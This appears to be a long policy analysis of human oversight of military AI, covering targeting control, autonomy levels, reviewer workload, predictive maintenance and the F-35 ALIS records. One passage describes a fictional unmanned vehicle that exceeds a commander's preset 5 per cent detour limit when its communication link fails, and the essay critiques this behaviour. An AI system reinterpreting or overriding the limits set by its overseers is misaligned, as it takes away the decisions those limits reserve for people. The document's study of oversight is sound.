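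Whether a military AI system uses force is separate from how autonomous it is, and *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, treats them as two dimensions. DiNapoli limits his argument to targeting and says that logistics uses appear less problematic "on their face". Many are less problematic, but an unarmed system can still get people killed, so severity has to be judged by the consequences of the particular decision.

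Four decisions show how the criteria work together:

| | Reorder oil filters | Move cargo to a later flight | Divert fuel before an attack | Fire at an incoming rocket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of a mistake | Some wasted money | A unit waits a day | Soldiers may die and the attack may fail | People on the base may die, or a friendly aircraft may be hit |
| Reversible? | Yes | Until the first flight leaves | Until the convoy passes the fork | No |
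| Time available | Days | Six hours | Twenty minutes | Seconds |
| Can a person judge it? | Yes, but with little to add | Yes, if they know the unit's plans | Yes, if they know the colonel's intent | Barely, in the time |
| Error rate | Known from past orders | Known from past schedules | Unknown for this road and this enemy | Known from firing trials |
| Form of control | Review afterwards, with a spending limit | Four-hour veto period for the receiving unit | Approval before action | Preset limits, with an operator who can stop the firing |

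Incoming rockets are an awkward case because the decision to fire is severe and irreversible, yet a person's approval adds little. The operator of the Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, has very little time to certify the target. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who thought this was close to the limit of what a person can react to. As with other missile defences, a person's judgement is more useful earlier, when deciding which part of the sky the gun may fire into and when to switch it off for friendly aircraft.

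The choice is harder when a decision has severe consequences and there is plenty of time to review it, but nobody on the staff can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. Requiring a person's approval would then add very little protection. The staff should either get the reviewer better information or stop using the software for that decision.

The choice should also change with experience. If the cargo scheduler starts moving blood supplies to later flights, the staff can require approval for medical cargo and keep the veto period for tents and tyres.

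### Levels of autonomy and what each asks of people

Annett and Giordano approach the same problem from the machine's side. In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, published in April 2026, they divide military AI into five levels and set out what people have to do at each:

| Level | What the system does | The person's role | Main risk | What the person or institution must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
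| 1. Assistive | Gathers data, finds patterns, recommends | Decides directly | Overconfidence in the output | Interpret and validate the output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and predicts outcomes | Decides, but relies on the AI | Fewer options and early bias | Question the assumptions and the model's logic |
| 3. Supervisory autonomy | Carries out limited tasks and adjusts within parameters | Oversees and can intervene | Passive monitoring | Intervene at set points and hold compulsory reviews |
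| 4. Conditional autonomy | Selects and carries out actions within defined missions | Designs and authorises beforehand | Responsibility spreads across the system's life | Build in ethical constraints and clear accountability |
| 5. High autonomy | Adapts and directs itself in complex settings | Oversees strategy, away from the action | Unclear attribution, escalation, loss of clear command | Validate before deployment and set limits in doctrine |

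The convoy software is at level 2, which may be riskier than it sounds. Annett and Giordano argue that risk rises when people engage less, not simply because a machine does more. On that view, a level 2 system with a bored reviewer could be more dangerous than a level 4 system whose limits a careful staff has tested. They offer this as a model and report no experiment comparing the two.

Like the loop labels, the levels fit single decisions better than whole systems. The table is most useful after the staff has chosen a form of control, because it shows how much work that choice creates. For example, "Question the assumptions" is a task that takes minutes of someone's time.

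Wei and Shu name four properties that the software must have for human authority to be real. They consider the phrase "human in the loop" inadequate, since a person can be present without being able to change anything. Their argument, like Annett and Giordano's, is conceptual.

The first is **contestability**, which means authorised people can reject or override an output without breaking the workflow. This depends partly on effort. If the major can approve a diversion with one click but has to build a new route by hand when he refuses, he will approve some that he doubts. **Traceability** means he can see which model, version, data and rules shaped the recommendation, so he notices when a fuel report is two days old. An **escalation structure** automatically sends ambiguous or high-consequence cases to someone more senior. A diversion that would leave any battalion with less than four hours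 of fuel might skip the major and go to the colonel.

The fourth property, **non-self-execution**, means that a model's output cannot directly trigger force, coercion or any strategically consequential action. This works for the fuel diversion but rules out a C-RAM gun in automatic mode, unless one argues that the people who set its limits have already authorised each shot. Wei and Shu had in mind commercial models for command support, where a person usually has time to decide. Their rule conflicts with current practice for weapons that must fire within seconds.

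### Judgement at the moment of action, or earlier

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that people are least reliable as a safeguard in the situations where armies most want one. He calls real-time override "structurally fragile" because an operator under fire is tired and frightened, has the same incomplete information as the system, and is less able to process it.

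In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one that may be carrying explosives or furniture. They look at its movements, its timing and how close it is to known threats. Santoro replies that if these cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, a model can in principle use them too, and if they are not, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress. He responds similarly to the objection that every battle is new, arguing that one exhausted person is unlikely to do better in a situation too novel for a model with extensive data.

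The remaining choice is between missing real threats and harming innocent people. If five of every hundred white vans are dangerous, a cautious setting might flag two of them and one harmless van, while a more aggressive setting might flag four of them and twelve harmless vans. No setting removes both errors, and Santoro argues that commanders, lawyers and political leaders should choose the balance in advance, so that it does not depend on how nervous the person at the checkpoint is. Operators would then watch for signs that the whole system was failing instead of second-guessing individual calls.

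Heller, a legal scholar, supports part of this case in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025). He cites dozens of cognitive psychologists on flaws in human decisions and complains that his critics offer no evidence that training can remove those flaws. Bo (2025) rejects the human-versus-machine comparison behind such arguments and disputes that gaps in accountability for wartime mistakes are inevitable. She has a point about the comparison, because commanders usually have to choose between combinations of people and software, and evidence that people are biased does not show which combination makes the fewest mistakes.

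Ramos (2026), a former Ranger platoon leader, gives the most personal reply in *We Shot the Wrong People*. Twenty hours into a firefight in Afghanistan in August 2009, radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was approaching. He authorised them to fire, they engaged the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

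The story seems to support Santoro, because a trained officer with good information still made the wrong call. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between his sources, but he objects to letting it make the decision. He argues that telling whether a child crouching by a road is playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb takes an understanding of intent that statistical pattern-matching does not provide. He allows that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where the surroundings are less cluttered. His argument about cluttered streets depends on AI being structurally unable to judge intent, which his own example cannot establish. But the example does show that everyone knew within minutes whose decision it had been, and Santoro's scheme would make that harder to know.

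Santoro argues that accountability extends to everyone in the chain, including engineers and buyers, with different consequences for honest mistakes, negligence and intentional wrongdoing. Military law already draws those distinctions. But spreading responsibility can also make it easier for people to evade it. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that the most pressing ethical risk is that commanders will use AI as a pretext for giving up their own responsibility for judgement. A commander who says that the designers had already settled the matter would be doing this.

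The monitoring role that Santoro gives operators has a statistical weakness as well. Suppose a system's error rate rises from one in a hundred to five in a hundred. It still has a 36 per cent chance of making no errors in its next twenty actions. At the old rate, it had an 18 per cent chance of making at least one. An operator who sees one error, or none, in twenty actions therefore has little evidence of whether the rate has changed. Monitoring for drift works well for a tool that makes hundreds of supply recommendations a day, but badly for one that attacks a few buildings a week.

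Approving only the final step leaves the earlier automated choices unchecked, but approving each of those as well would sacrifice the speed that made the AI attractive. Annett and Giordano, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*, propose instead building the commander's intent into the software as a weighting function. The function would preserve slow-changing elements, such as the purpose of the mission, and strengthen or dampen fast reactions to local events according to the risk. They describe what it should achieve, but not how a staff would turn a statement such as "the southern battalion attacks at dawn" into numbers.

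Deveraux also looks for judgement in the whole process, and his method is closer to ordinary staff work. He proposes that when a trained and certified staff plans a lawful engagement, its planning should count as the human judgement required to launch an autonomous weapon. The staff would have to complete a checklist setting flight paths, engagement areas, permitted targets in each phase, and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. A supply officer could use much the same list for a cargo drone, with permitted loads in place of targets.

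DiNapoli offers the most workable compromise. He considers control meaningful if people can still understand and shape a system's outcomes. They can do this as designers and testers, as operators or as supervisors, and less involvement in one role requires more in another. Full human approval can therefore partly make up for a poorly tested model, while a system that acts by itself needs much more testing. He also reports that the Red Cross doubts that control during development and deployment can compensate for little or no control when a weapon selects and attacks its targets. That doubt is why some groups want a fixed minimum. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asks Congress to set a statutory minimum for human involvement in lethal engagement decisions, which no amount of earlier testing could replace.

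The trade-off between roles seems right for sustainment. Requiring a minimum level of human involvement in every decision would be hard to justify there, since an order for oil filters doesn't need a person's approval. A fixed minimum is more useful for lethal force, because a commander can't argue it away when she is short of time.

### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

Since about 2014, diplomats and campaigners have discussed this question under the name "meaningful human control", usually about weapons, without agreeing on a definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace this concept. They take control to mean that an operator directly oversees a system and can intervene. Such control needs a constant data link, which an enemy can jam, and it gives up the speed of autonomy. They prefer to treat the machine somewhat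 like a subordinate under mission command, who decides how to carry out the commander's intent.

The paper illustrates the idea with a fictional casualty evacuation. A soldier needs surgery, but enemy missiles keep helicopters away. The commander puts him in an unmanned ground vehicle, which offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a slower one under trees, and a steep, well-hidden one that might exhaust the vehicle's battery. The commander chooses the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. It must report if its risk of detection rises above normal, and notify the commander with a recommendation if a route change adds more than 5 per cent to the journey.

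Dry ground starts throwing up dust, so the vehicle slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent, which is within the limit, so the vehicle only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour adds 7 per cent, so the vehicle asks for guidance, but the message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander receives the news while the vehicle is partway along the detour and approves, and the soldier reaches the surgeons.

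Hepworth and colleagues present the detour as disciplined initiative, what a good corporal would have done, but the vehicle also overrode a preset limit. The commander's order did not specify what the vehicle should do if the link failed, and its software gave priority to the mission. That was sensible with a bleeding soldier on board and a 2-point overrun, but the same behaviour would be alarming with a load of ammunition and a detour past a school. Anyone who writes such an order should state whether each limit is firm or may give way to the commander's intent, and whether permission to act ends if communication is lost.

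The paper acknowledges that a machine cannot take part in mutual trust, one of the principles of mission command, though it suggests that the other five it examines can apply in some form. It also describes a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training makes it favour familiar signals. The soldiers might conclude that the vehicle has grown fond of him. A commander who reads loyalty or good sense into such a machine may give it more freedom than its testing supports.

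Accountability is less settled than they suggest. They would secure it at the unit level, through the controls and norms of the whole human-machine team. But American doctrine requires an individual to command, so a named person in that unit still has to answer for the detour. In the story, that person is plainly the commander, who chose the vehicle, the route and the limits.

DiNapoli defends the older term, but his disagreement with Hepworth and colleagues is smaller than their choice of terms suggests. Under his broad definition, the 5 per cent limit, the months of testing and the commander's later approval are all forms of control. Hepworth and colleagues reject a narrower kind, in which someone watches continuously, ready to stop the machine. The two sides disagree about whether a machine may exceed a limit because it calculates that the commander would want it to. For routine supply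 runs, a commander could reasonably allow that after enough trials. In decisions about using force, a machine that reinterprets its limits takes over part of the decision that those limits were meant to reserve for a person.

### When recommendations outnumber reviewers

Each form of control takes someone's time, and armed forces tend to have less of it than they plan for. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported this concern from a Washington hearing in September. Logistics staff can calculate whether they face this shortage.

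Suppose the convoy software produces 600 recommendations a day, and two officers review them, each on a 12-hour shift. A proper check takes six minutes because the officer has to open the fuel reports, look at the road and compare the result with the colonel's intent. In their combined 24 hours, the officers can check at most 240 recommendations, so the other 360 need another form of control. If meals, handovers and telephone calls leave each officer ten hours for checking, the total falls to 200.

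The daily total also does not show peaks in workload. If 60 recommendations arrive in the hour before an attack, the officer on duty can check only 10 of them, and quiet periods at other times of day do not help with the other 50.

The simplest remedy is to add reviewers. Checking all 600 recommendations properly takes 60 hours of work, or five officers on 12-hour shifts, so the brigade would have to find three more. That may be worth it for a few days around a major attack. The two existing officers could instead approve everything faster, at 2.4 minutes each, but then no recommendation would get the check that the staff considers adequate.

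Letting recommendations expire when no one has checked them keeps people nominally in charge. This is safe when the existing plan is safe, as with a proposal to rearrange a warehouse, but dangerous when the recommendation was a warning that a battalion was about to run out of fuel.

A veto period would not solve the problem if the two officers held the veto, because they have no time left to look at the 360 before the period ends. Their silence would mean only that they were busy. The veto has to go to people with spare attention and relevant knowledge, such as the supply sergeants of the units due to receive the goods. A sergeant who gets four notices a day can read them all, and will know if the unit is about to move.

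Preset limits suit small, repetitive decisions, such as moving general stores between depots, but not decisions about fuel, ammunition or medical supplies. Someone then has to review a sample afterwards, which takes time from the same two officers. In one workable division, the officers would review 220 recommendations a day for approval, 300 would go through within preset limits, and the receiving units could veto the remaining 80. The officers would use their remaining 20 checks on a random sample of the other 380. Twenty checks a day are too few to reveal a rare fault quickly, but a month of them covers about 600 cases, enough to show whether the limits are roughly right.

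That division works only if no more than 220 of the recommendations are serious enough to need approval. If 400 are, the brigade needs more officers or a slower system, and relabelling 180 serious decisions as routine would only hide the shortage. The list of decisions should also include how to choose which 220 go to a person. If the software sends people only its low-confidence recommendations, they will never see its high-confidence errors. It is safer to choose by consequences, so that every diversion of fuel, ammunition or medical supplies goes to an officer, whatever the software's confidence.

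## AI diagnostics and the decision to ground or release equipment

Suppose maintenance software predicts that a gearbox bearing in one of the colonel's fuel trucks will fail after about 50 more hours of driving. The convoy leaves in two hours and will be on the road for twelve. Leaving the truck behind means less fuel for a battalion, but if it goes and the bearing seizes, it may block a narrow road for every truck behind it. No general rule specifies who must approve a fuel diversion, but the Army decided long before AI who may ground or release a faulty truck.

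### From sensor reading to signature

Predictive maintenance means repairing a machine when data suggest it will soon fail, instead of on a fixed date or after it breaks. The Army's oil analysis programme, which tests samples from engines and transmissions, is an older form. Newer systems use far more data, but a person still gives the final sign-off.

Sensors on a truck record vibration, temperature and fault codes as it drives, and the software adds the truck's mileage and repair history. The software compares the readings with earlier ones from the same truck and with those from similar trucks. If the vibration has grown stronger at the frequency a worn bearing produces, the likely cause is the bearing rather than, for example, a loose bracket.

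The software then estimates how long the bearing will last. Suppose the vibration reading has risen from 2 to 4 over the past 100 hours of driving, and bearings of this type tend to fail at about 5. At that rate, the bearing has 50 hours left. Real bearings wear less evenly, often faster towards the end, so a range such as 20 to 80 hours is more realistic. The chance of a failure in the next twelve hours would be even more useful to the colonel, because the truck will be away that long.

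Finally, the software drafts a work order to replace the bearing at the next service. Up to this point, the software is providing decision support. A mechanic then inspects the truck, and someone signs the entry that grounds or releases it. By then, an error at the start can look convincing. For example, a loose sensor also produces a rising vibration reading, and the resulting work order looks like any other.

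### Who holds the signature now

The U.S. Army's *The Army Maintenance Management System (TAMMS) Users Manual* (2005) defines symbols for faults on ground equipment. An X marks a fault that makes the equipment inoperative, and nobody may authorise or order its use until someone repairs the fault or changes the status. A circled X allows use within set limits despite such a fault. A diagonal slash marks a less serious fault.

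Each symbol records the judgement of the person who inspected, operated or repaired the equipment. Under the manual, "No one orders an individual to change a status symbol." A commander who disagrees, or the commander's designated representative, enters the fault again on the next open line with a different symbol, so both judgements stay on the form.

The commander or representative may allow limited use by changing an X to a circled X, usually for a single operation. They must first make sure that the use will not endanger the crew or damage the equipment further, although according to the manual it always carries some risk. The status returns to X when the day's or mission's dispatch ends. If the fault made the equipment "not mission capable" for reporting purposes, the time it spends in limited use is still reported as not mission capable. After a repair, a qualified person who did not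 do the work must inspect it and sign it off.

The manual is from 2005, and some of its details may have changed. The active edition of the regulation above it, the U.S. Army's *Army Materiel Maintenance Policy*, dates from February 2023, and the Army's *A New Era in Army Maintenance* describes a major revision of that regulation and its companion procedures. A unit should check the current wording before relying on the manual's rules.

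The rules for Army aircraft are stricter. Lewis explains in *Deferred Maintenance* that an aircraft overdue for a scheduled inspection has X status even if nothing is known to be wrong with it. Only a commander may postpone essential maintenance, and only in an operational emergency, when combat, weather or environmental conditions require a flight to evacuate aircraft, people or essential equipment. Arriving at a port with overdue inspections after a long voyage does not count as an operational emergency.

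An aircraft with an X may make a one-time flight to a place that can repair it if the benefits outweigh the risk. The commander, a designated representative, or a manager of equal standing at a contract maintenance activity can authorise the flight, so the person who signs is sometimes a contractor. The aircraft must stop at the first facility able to do the work. The US Air Force and Navy also require a named person to release each aircraft, through an exceptional release in the Air Force and a safe-for-flight certification in the Navy.

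### What an AI finding may change

The symbols mostly describe a machine's present condition, so they do not suit predictions well. The closest match in the 2005 manual is a rule that lets a unit use a diagonal slash to record work pending on an anticipated "not mission capable" condition. The worn bearing would get a slash until a mechanic found a disabling fault. The commander could also ground the truck earlier, since the manual allows an X for equipment that a commander judges unable to do its mission. The AI finding can therefore be a reason to inspect or ground the truck, but it should not change the symbol by itself.

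The software also should not clear an X, change it to a circled X, sign off a repair or postpone an inspection. If a helicopter part is due for inspection today and is not inspected, the aircraft is overdue tomorrow, even if the software predicts that the part will last another 200 hours.

Software can safely restore a restriction that a person has already set. Lewis describes a setting in the Army's aircraft maintenance software that automatically returns an aircraft to X status after its one-time flight, so the permission to fly does not become permanent.

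It can be reasonable to let software ground a machine too. For a warning about a helicopter's main gearbox, a needless one-hour delay does little harm compared with a crash. A short automatic hold that ends once a qualified person has inspected the part would suit such faults. It would be much less suitable for a truck under fire, because stopping the truck could be more dangerous than the fault. There, the software should warn the driver and leave the engine running. Even a useful hold becomes a burden when it is triggered too often for the wrong reasons, as F-35 squadrons found.

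### How bad records grounded sound F-35s

The Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), built by Lockheed Martin, tracked maintenance, parts and missions for the F-35 fighter. In March 2020 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, published *F-35 Sustainment*, which reported findings from visits to five American F-35 sites. According to the report, certain parts had an electronic record that included how much longer they could stay in service. F-35 policy required a complete set of these records in ALIS before an aircraft could fly.

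Users at all five sites said records were frequently wrong, corrupt or missing. When this happened, ALIS signalled that the aircraft should stay on the ground, often when mechanics knew the parts were safe and correctly installed. Over six months in 2019, users at one site had between 0 and 400 record problems a week. The Pentagon's inspector general had earlier found that 213 of the 263 spare parts delivered to one site in June 2018 came without electronic records.

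Squadron leaders could decide to fly anyway, and sometimes did. Users at one site said their leaders commonly released aircraft with more than 20 bad or missing records. The practice varied by site and type of part. Mechanics also kept their own spreadsheets because they did not always trust ALIS. One site estimated that this work took its mechanics 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year.

These were record-keeping errors rather than prediction errors, but they show what happens when a system raises the same alarm for missing paperwork and a dangerous part. The leaders who overrode ALIS probably had good reason in most cases, since their mechanics had seen the parts. But users warned GAO that squadrons which kept ignoring false alerts might ignore a real one. One commander generally required his mechanics to fix data problems before a flight, but said that in wartime his squadron would fly with the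 problems unresolved and accept the risk.

ALIS also failed to record some real faults. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report* describes instabilities in the F-35's mission systems that could force a pilot to reset them in flight. The Pentagon's test office found that ALIS could not automatically log these events in its maintenance records, and pilots typically did not log them by hand. A mechanic checking ALIS could therefore see a warning about a sound part but no record of a fault that had occurred in flight.

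### What has replaced ALIS

Since 2020, the Pentagon has been replacing ALIS in stages with the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN). In September 2020, Marines in Arizona moved a squadron of F-35Bs onto the first new servers, but according to the F-35 Joint Program Office's *Team Edwards helps pave way for new F-35 ODIN hardware* (2020), those servers still ran ALIS software. By January 2022, the office had fielded 14 sets of the new hardware and replaced all the first-generation unclassified servers. The transition was still under way in February 2026, when the Pentagon placed a $47.6 million order with Lockheed Martin that included more of the work. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet* (2026) describes ODIN as faster, smaller and more secure than ALIS, but these features don't show how well it works in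 a squadron.

GAO recommended in 2014 that the Pentagon measure how well ALIS performed. According to status notes added to GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020), the Pentagon demonstrated a process for measuring ODIN's performance in April 2026. The measures include how quickly users can complete certain maintenance tasks and how ODIN affects aircraft readiness. The notes contain no results, so it is unclear whether ODIN grounds fewer sound aircraft than ALIS did.

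GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that the share of time American F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67 per cent in fiscal 2021 to 44 per cent in fiscal 2025. The programme office blamed problems such as missing spare parts, slow depot repairs and corrosion. Air Force officials attributed the 2025 decline partly to new aircraft that arrived unready because of software delays. Better diagnostics would help with these problems only to a limited extent, since a part predicted to fail still needs a replacement.

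### The false-alarm sum

Good records do not remove false alarms. Suppose the colonel's brigade has 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are about to fail. The software detects 90 per cent of the failing vehicles and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones:

| | About to fail | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 flagged vehicles, or 27 per cent, are about to fail, even though the software catches 90 per cent of failures. Sound vehicles outnumber failing ones 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than correct ones.

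A rule to ground every flagged vehicle would take 3.7 vehicles off the road for each failure it prevented. That might be justified for helicopters, where a failure can kill everyone on board, but it might not be for trucks just before an attack. If the colonel needs 950 vehicles to move her brigade, the rule would leave her with too few, 933, even though 980 are sound. It would also miss the two failing vehicles that the software did not flag.

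A mechanic may develop the opposite of automation bias. Nearly three out of four flagged vehicles turn out to be sound, so after a few weeks he may understandably stop looking carefully. If he inspects only one flagged vehicle in three, picked more or less at random, he can expect to find 6 of the 18 failing vehicles. The other 12 go out on the road with the two that the software missed. If he ignores every flag, the software the brigade paid for prevents none of the 20 failures.

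Quickly inspecting each flagged vehicle before grounding it helps with both problems. Suppose a half-hour check clears 45 of the 49 sound vehicles but also one of the 18 failing ones. The brigade then grounds 21 vehicles instead of 67, and the checks take about 34 hours of mechanics' time. It misses three failures in total instead of two. That is probably worthwhile for a fuel truck, but for a helicopter gearbox the additional missed failure might be unacceptable.

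The staff could also ask for a stricter alarm that flags only the clearest cases. It might catch 15 of the 20 failing vehicles and raise just 10 false alarms. Mechanics would trust its 25 flags more, but five failures would go unflagged. The staff should include this setting on their list of hidden decisions because it determines which failures nobody looks for. The Army office responsible for the vehicle should choose the setting with the commanders who use the vehicle, and the supplier should not change it alone.

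The share of flags that are correct also depends on how many vehicles are close to failure. After a month of hard driving in the desert, that might be 100 of the fleet's 1,000 vehicles. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, the software would flag 90 of those 100 and 45 sound vehicles, so two flags in three would be correct. If a mechanic had learned to ignore flags in peacetime, most of the flags he ignored now would be correct.

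To measure these rates, someone has to examine at least a sample of the removed parts and count any breakdown in an unflagged vehicle as an error by the software. If mechanics replace every flagged bearing and throw the old one away, nobody learns which bearings were failing.

### Predictive and remote maintenance in 2025 and 2026

The Army is expanding these tools quickly. *ALARACT 004/2026 Weapon System 360 Army Release and User Group Implementation* (2026), an official message reposted by Army National Guard AGR Jobs, announced the Army-wide deployment of Weapon System 360 in February. In *Army Maintenance Modernization* (2026), an issue of the Army's logistics bulletin, Army Sustainment, Lieutenant General Christopher Mohan, the head of Army Materiel Command, writes that he wants to pair it with predictive maintenance to show readiness risks across the Army. The same issue describes Griffin,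 a project that uses machine learning on sensor data and maintenance records to predict when aircraft components will fail, often before conventional diagnostics find a fault.

Published results are much harder to find. The article on Griffin gives no detection or false-alarm rate. Robitaille (2025), writing for a European organisation of land force commanders, describes the benefits of predictive maintenance for armoured vehicles without measured results. By contrast, an article in the same issue as the Griffin article reports that cold spray, a technique for rebuilding worn metal parts, saved $6 million on 13 parts after an initial investment of $82,000.

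The services have also been slow to adopt predictive maintenance. A December 2022 GAO audit found that they had made limited progress about twenty years after the Pentagon first told them to adopt it, and had not consistently measured whether it worked. In GAO's June 2026 report on the F-35, for example, programme officials said that maintainers waited until parts ran out before ordering more, when they could have used available data to predict the best time to order.

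At least one case of remote maintenance, in which a distant expert helps a mechanic by video, is well documented. In 2025, an M119 howitzer from the 25th Infantry Division broke down during an exercise in the Philippines. The damage was to the recuperator, which returns the barrel to its firing position after recoil, and to an attached bracket. Spare parts could not arrive before the exercise ended, and commanders pressed for other options, including making a new bracket on the spot.

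Major Sean McLachlan recounts in Army Sustainment that the unit sent video, photographs and data to engineers elsewhere in the Army. They explained that a bracket machined from solid aluminium would be 15 to 20 per cent stronger than the cast original, which could shift stress onto seals and welds during firing. The unit had no means of testing the part. No repair resulted, but the engineers' advice gave the commanders a technical reason to stop pushing for one and relieved the mechanics of pressure to improvise. An AI system that suggested a plausible way to make the bracket could have made matters worse if nobody qualified had checked the suggestion.

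The Army has also tested smart glasses for this work. At a base in Washington State in September 2025, remote experts guided soldiers through repairs on an infantry vehicle, and the testers compared voice guidance, video guidance and in-person help. They found that it was difficult to pick out a component in a crowded space and to choose the right tool. The account in Army Sustainment does not report how the three methods compared on speed or accuracy.

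Second Lieutenant Denzell Beecham, who was training as a logistics officer, writes in the same issue that predictive systems find problems early but do not settle who confirms the diagnosis or how a commander should manage the risk when the equipment cannot be evacuated. Units too often improvise the answers. The Army's older rules settle part of this by assigning the inspection to a qualified person and the risk to the commander, but they do not settle whether a remote expert can do the inspection. A reasonable rule would let the expert advise but leave the signature to someone who can physically examine the equipment.

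Two other officers, Lieutenant Colonel David Paddock and Captain Jeremy Kilbride, argue that people are the weak point in maintenance data. They write that soldiers adjust reports to avoid scrutiny, enter data badly or fill gaps with assumptions, and that AI trained on such reports gives precise-looking but flawed advice. They want cheap sensors to record fuel levels, parts used and working hours directly. They are probably right about routine measurements, because a wish to avoid scrutiny does not affect sensor readings. But ALIS had trouble with electronic records that were supposed to move automatically, so removing human entry does not guarantee good data.

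When a repair is complete in the imagined motor pool, "no one reports success — the system observes it." The 2005 manual requires a qualified person who did not do the work to inspect the repair of a disabling fault. Sensors could record that a mechanic fitted the new part and spent two hours on it, but miss that he left a bolt loose. The Army could let sensors fill in the form and still require the inspection by a second person.

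Failures that go unflagged will matter more if the Army reduces routine servicing. Its Chief of Staff worries that soldiers service vehicles too often, and a new programme aims to replace fixed service dates with a schedule based on use. This should save work, but routine services also let soldiers find faults that no sensor detected. If a wrong mileage entry delays a service, no alarm will sound and no one will have to approve the delay.

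### What the screen should show

For the fuel truck, a useful screen would identify the bearing and show that its vibration has doubled over 100 hours of driving. It would give the age of the latest reading and the chance of failure during the planned trip, perhaps 2 per cent. It would also show how many earlier flags of the same kind mechanics had confirmed, such as 16 of the last 60, and suggest a half-hour check that could confirm or rule out the fault. A single red light or a "health score" of 62 would give the mechanic much less useful information.

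The screen should also separate detected faults, which call for a mechanic, from missing records, which may need only a clerk. It should distinguish "no fault found" from "no data received", because a truck with a dead sensor can otherwise appear to have no faults.

### Who may overrule whom

Mechanics and commanders may override a warning for different reasons. A mechanic may find that the warning is wrong because the bearing is sound and the sensor is loose. Or the warning may be right, but the commander may decide that the mission is worth the risk. The mechanic is qualified to judge the bearing's condition but has no authority to accept the risk for the crew, while the commander can accept that risk but does not change the bearing's condition by doing so. In the F-35 squadrons, leaders were formally accepting risk on aircraft that their mechanics often considered safe, which made it hard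 to tell real risks from paperwork problems.

The table applies this distinction. The second and third rows follow the 2005 manual, and the others extend its reasoning to AI.

| Disagreement | Who decides | What should justify the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags a fault and the mechanic finds none | The mechanic, with a second inspector if a failure could kill | The check performed and its result |
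| The mechanic marks an X and the commander wants to use the truck | The commander or designated representative, who may allow limited use | The mission, the limits on use and the risk to the crew |
| The commander thinks the mechanic's symbol is wrong | The commander or designated representative, who adds a new entry without altering the old one | A technical reason from someone who knows the equipment |
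| The software shows a healthy truck and the mechanic finds a disabling fault | The mechanic, whose X stands | The fault itself |
| The software shows a completed repair and the inspector rejects it | The inspector | The defect found in the work |

The justification for overriding an AI warning should be short enough to write in a busy motor pool but specific enough for someone else to check. "Sensor loose, tightened, reading normal" is adequate, but "mission need" is too vague unless the commander also states what risk the crew is taking. An override should expire at the end of the day or mission, as a circled X does, so that the next shift has to check the flagged part again. If mechanics keep rejecting the same warning, the office that manages the software should investigate before they start ignoring it.

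Some officers want commanders to have more freedom. Besaw (2026), in *From Regulation to Reality*, argues that Army logistics policy should replace rigid mandates with a flexible framework based on outcomes. There is much more room for flexibility in command decisions than in technical findings, because a commander in combat may have good reasons to accept more risk than a peacetime rule allows. But if the revised regulation let commanders order a mechanic to change a finding, the colonel could send her fuel truck out with a clean record, and its driver would have no way of knowing about the bearing.

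## AI in supply, purchasing and movement planning

If the colonel leaves the faulty truck behind, she needs a new bearing for it and another way to get its fuel to the battalion. Software can help with both by forecasting what each unit will use, dividing scarce stock, choosing routes and ordering parts. But its recommendations depend on the goal it is given, and choosing that goal when fuel is short is a command decision.

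### From forecasts to ranked plans

Planning starts with a forecast of demand. In Army Sustainment (2025), Lieutenant General Mohan describes algorithms that combine past consumption, current trends and operational plans to predict the need for supplies, spare parts and services. A simple fuel forecast for an attack might multiply 40 tanks by ten hours of running and 150 litres an hour, which gives 60,000 litres. The software could then adjust the total to match what similar units burned on similar ground. If the attack takes twelve hours instead of ten, the same multiplication gives 72,000 litres, so a good forecast depends on the operational plan as well as the fuel records.

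A program called an optimiser then uses the forecast and the available stocks, trucks and routes to search for the plan that scores best against a stated goal. It discards plans that break a limit, such as those that need more trucks than the brigade has, and ranks the rest. Changing the goal can change the ranking even if the stocks and routes stay the same.

Suppose a convoy carrying 70,000 litres of fuel can take either of two roads. The short road takes three hours, with a 4 per cent chance of losing the whole convoy. The long road takes six hours, with a 1 per cent chance. If the goal is to maximise the average amount of fuel delivered, the optimiser picks the long road, which delivers 69,300 litres on average, compared with 67,200 for the short road. If the goal is to deliver fuel before an attack that starts in five hours, it picks the short road, at four times the risk to the drivers.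 In either case, the optimiser does not factor in the drivers' lives unless someone adds them to the goal.

### What the Army and Marine Corps trials have found

The Army is building such forecasts into Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), its new command network. *NGC2 at the Tactical Edge* (Olsen, 2026) describes four layers. The transport layer moves data between units, even under electronic attack, and the infrastructure layer provides computing and storage near the front. The data layer filters and checks reports from sensors and vehicles. The application layer turns the result into advice, such as a notice that Bravo Company will need fuel in 18 hours and a recommendation for where to position it in advance.

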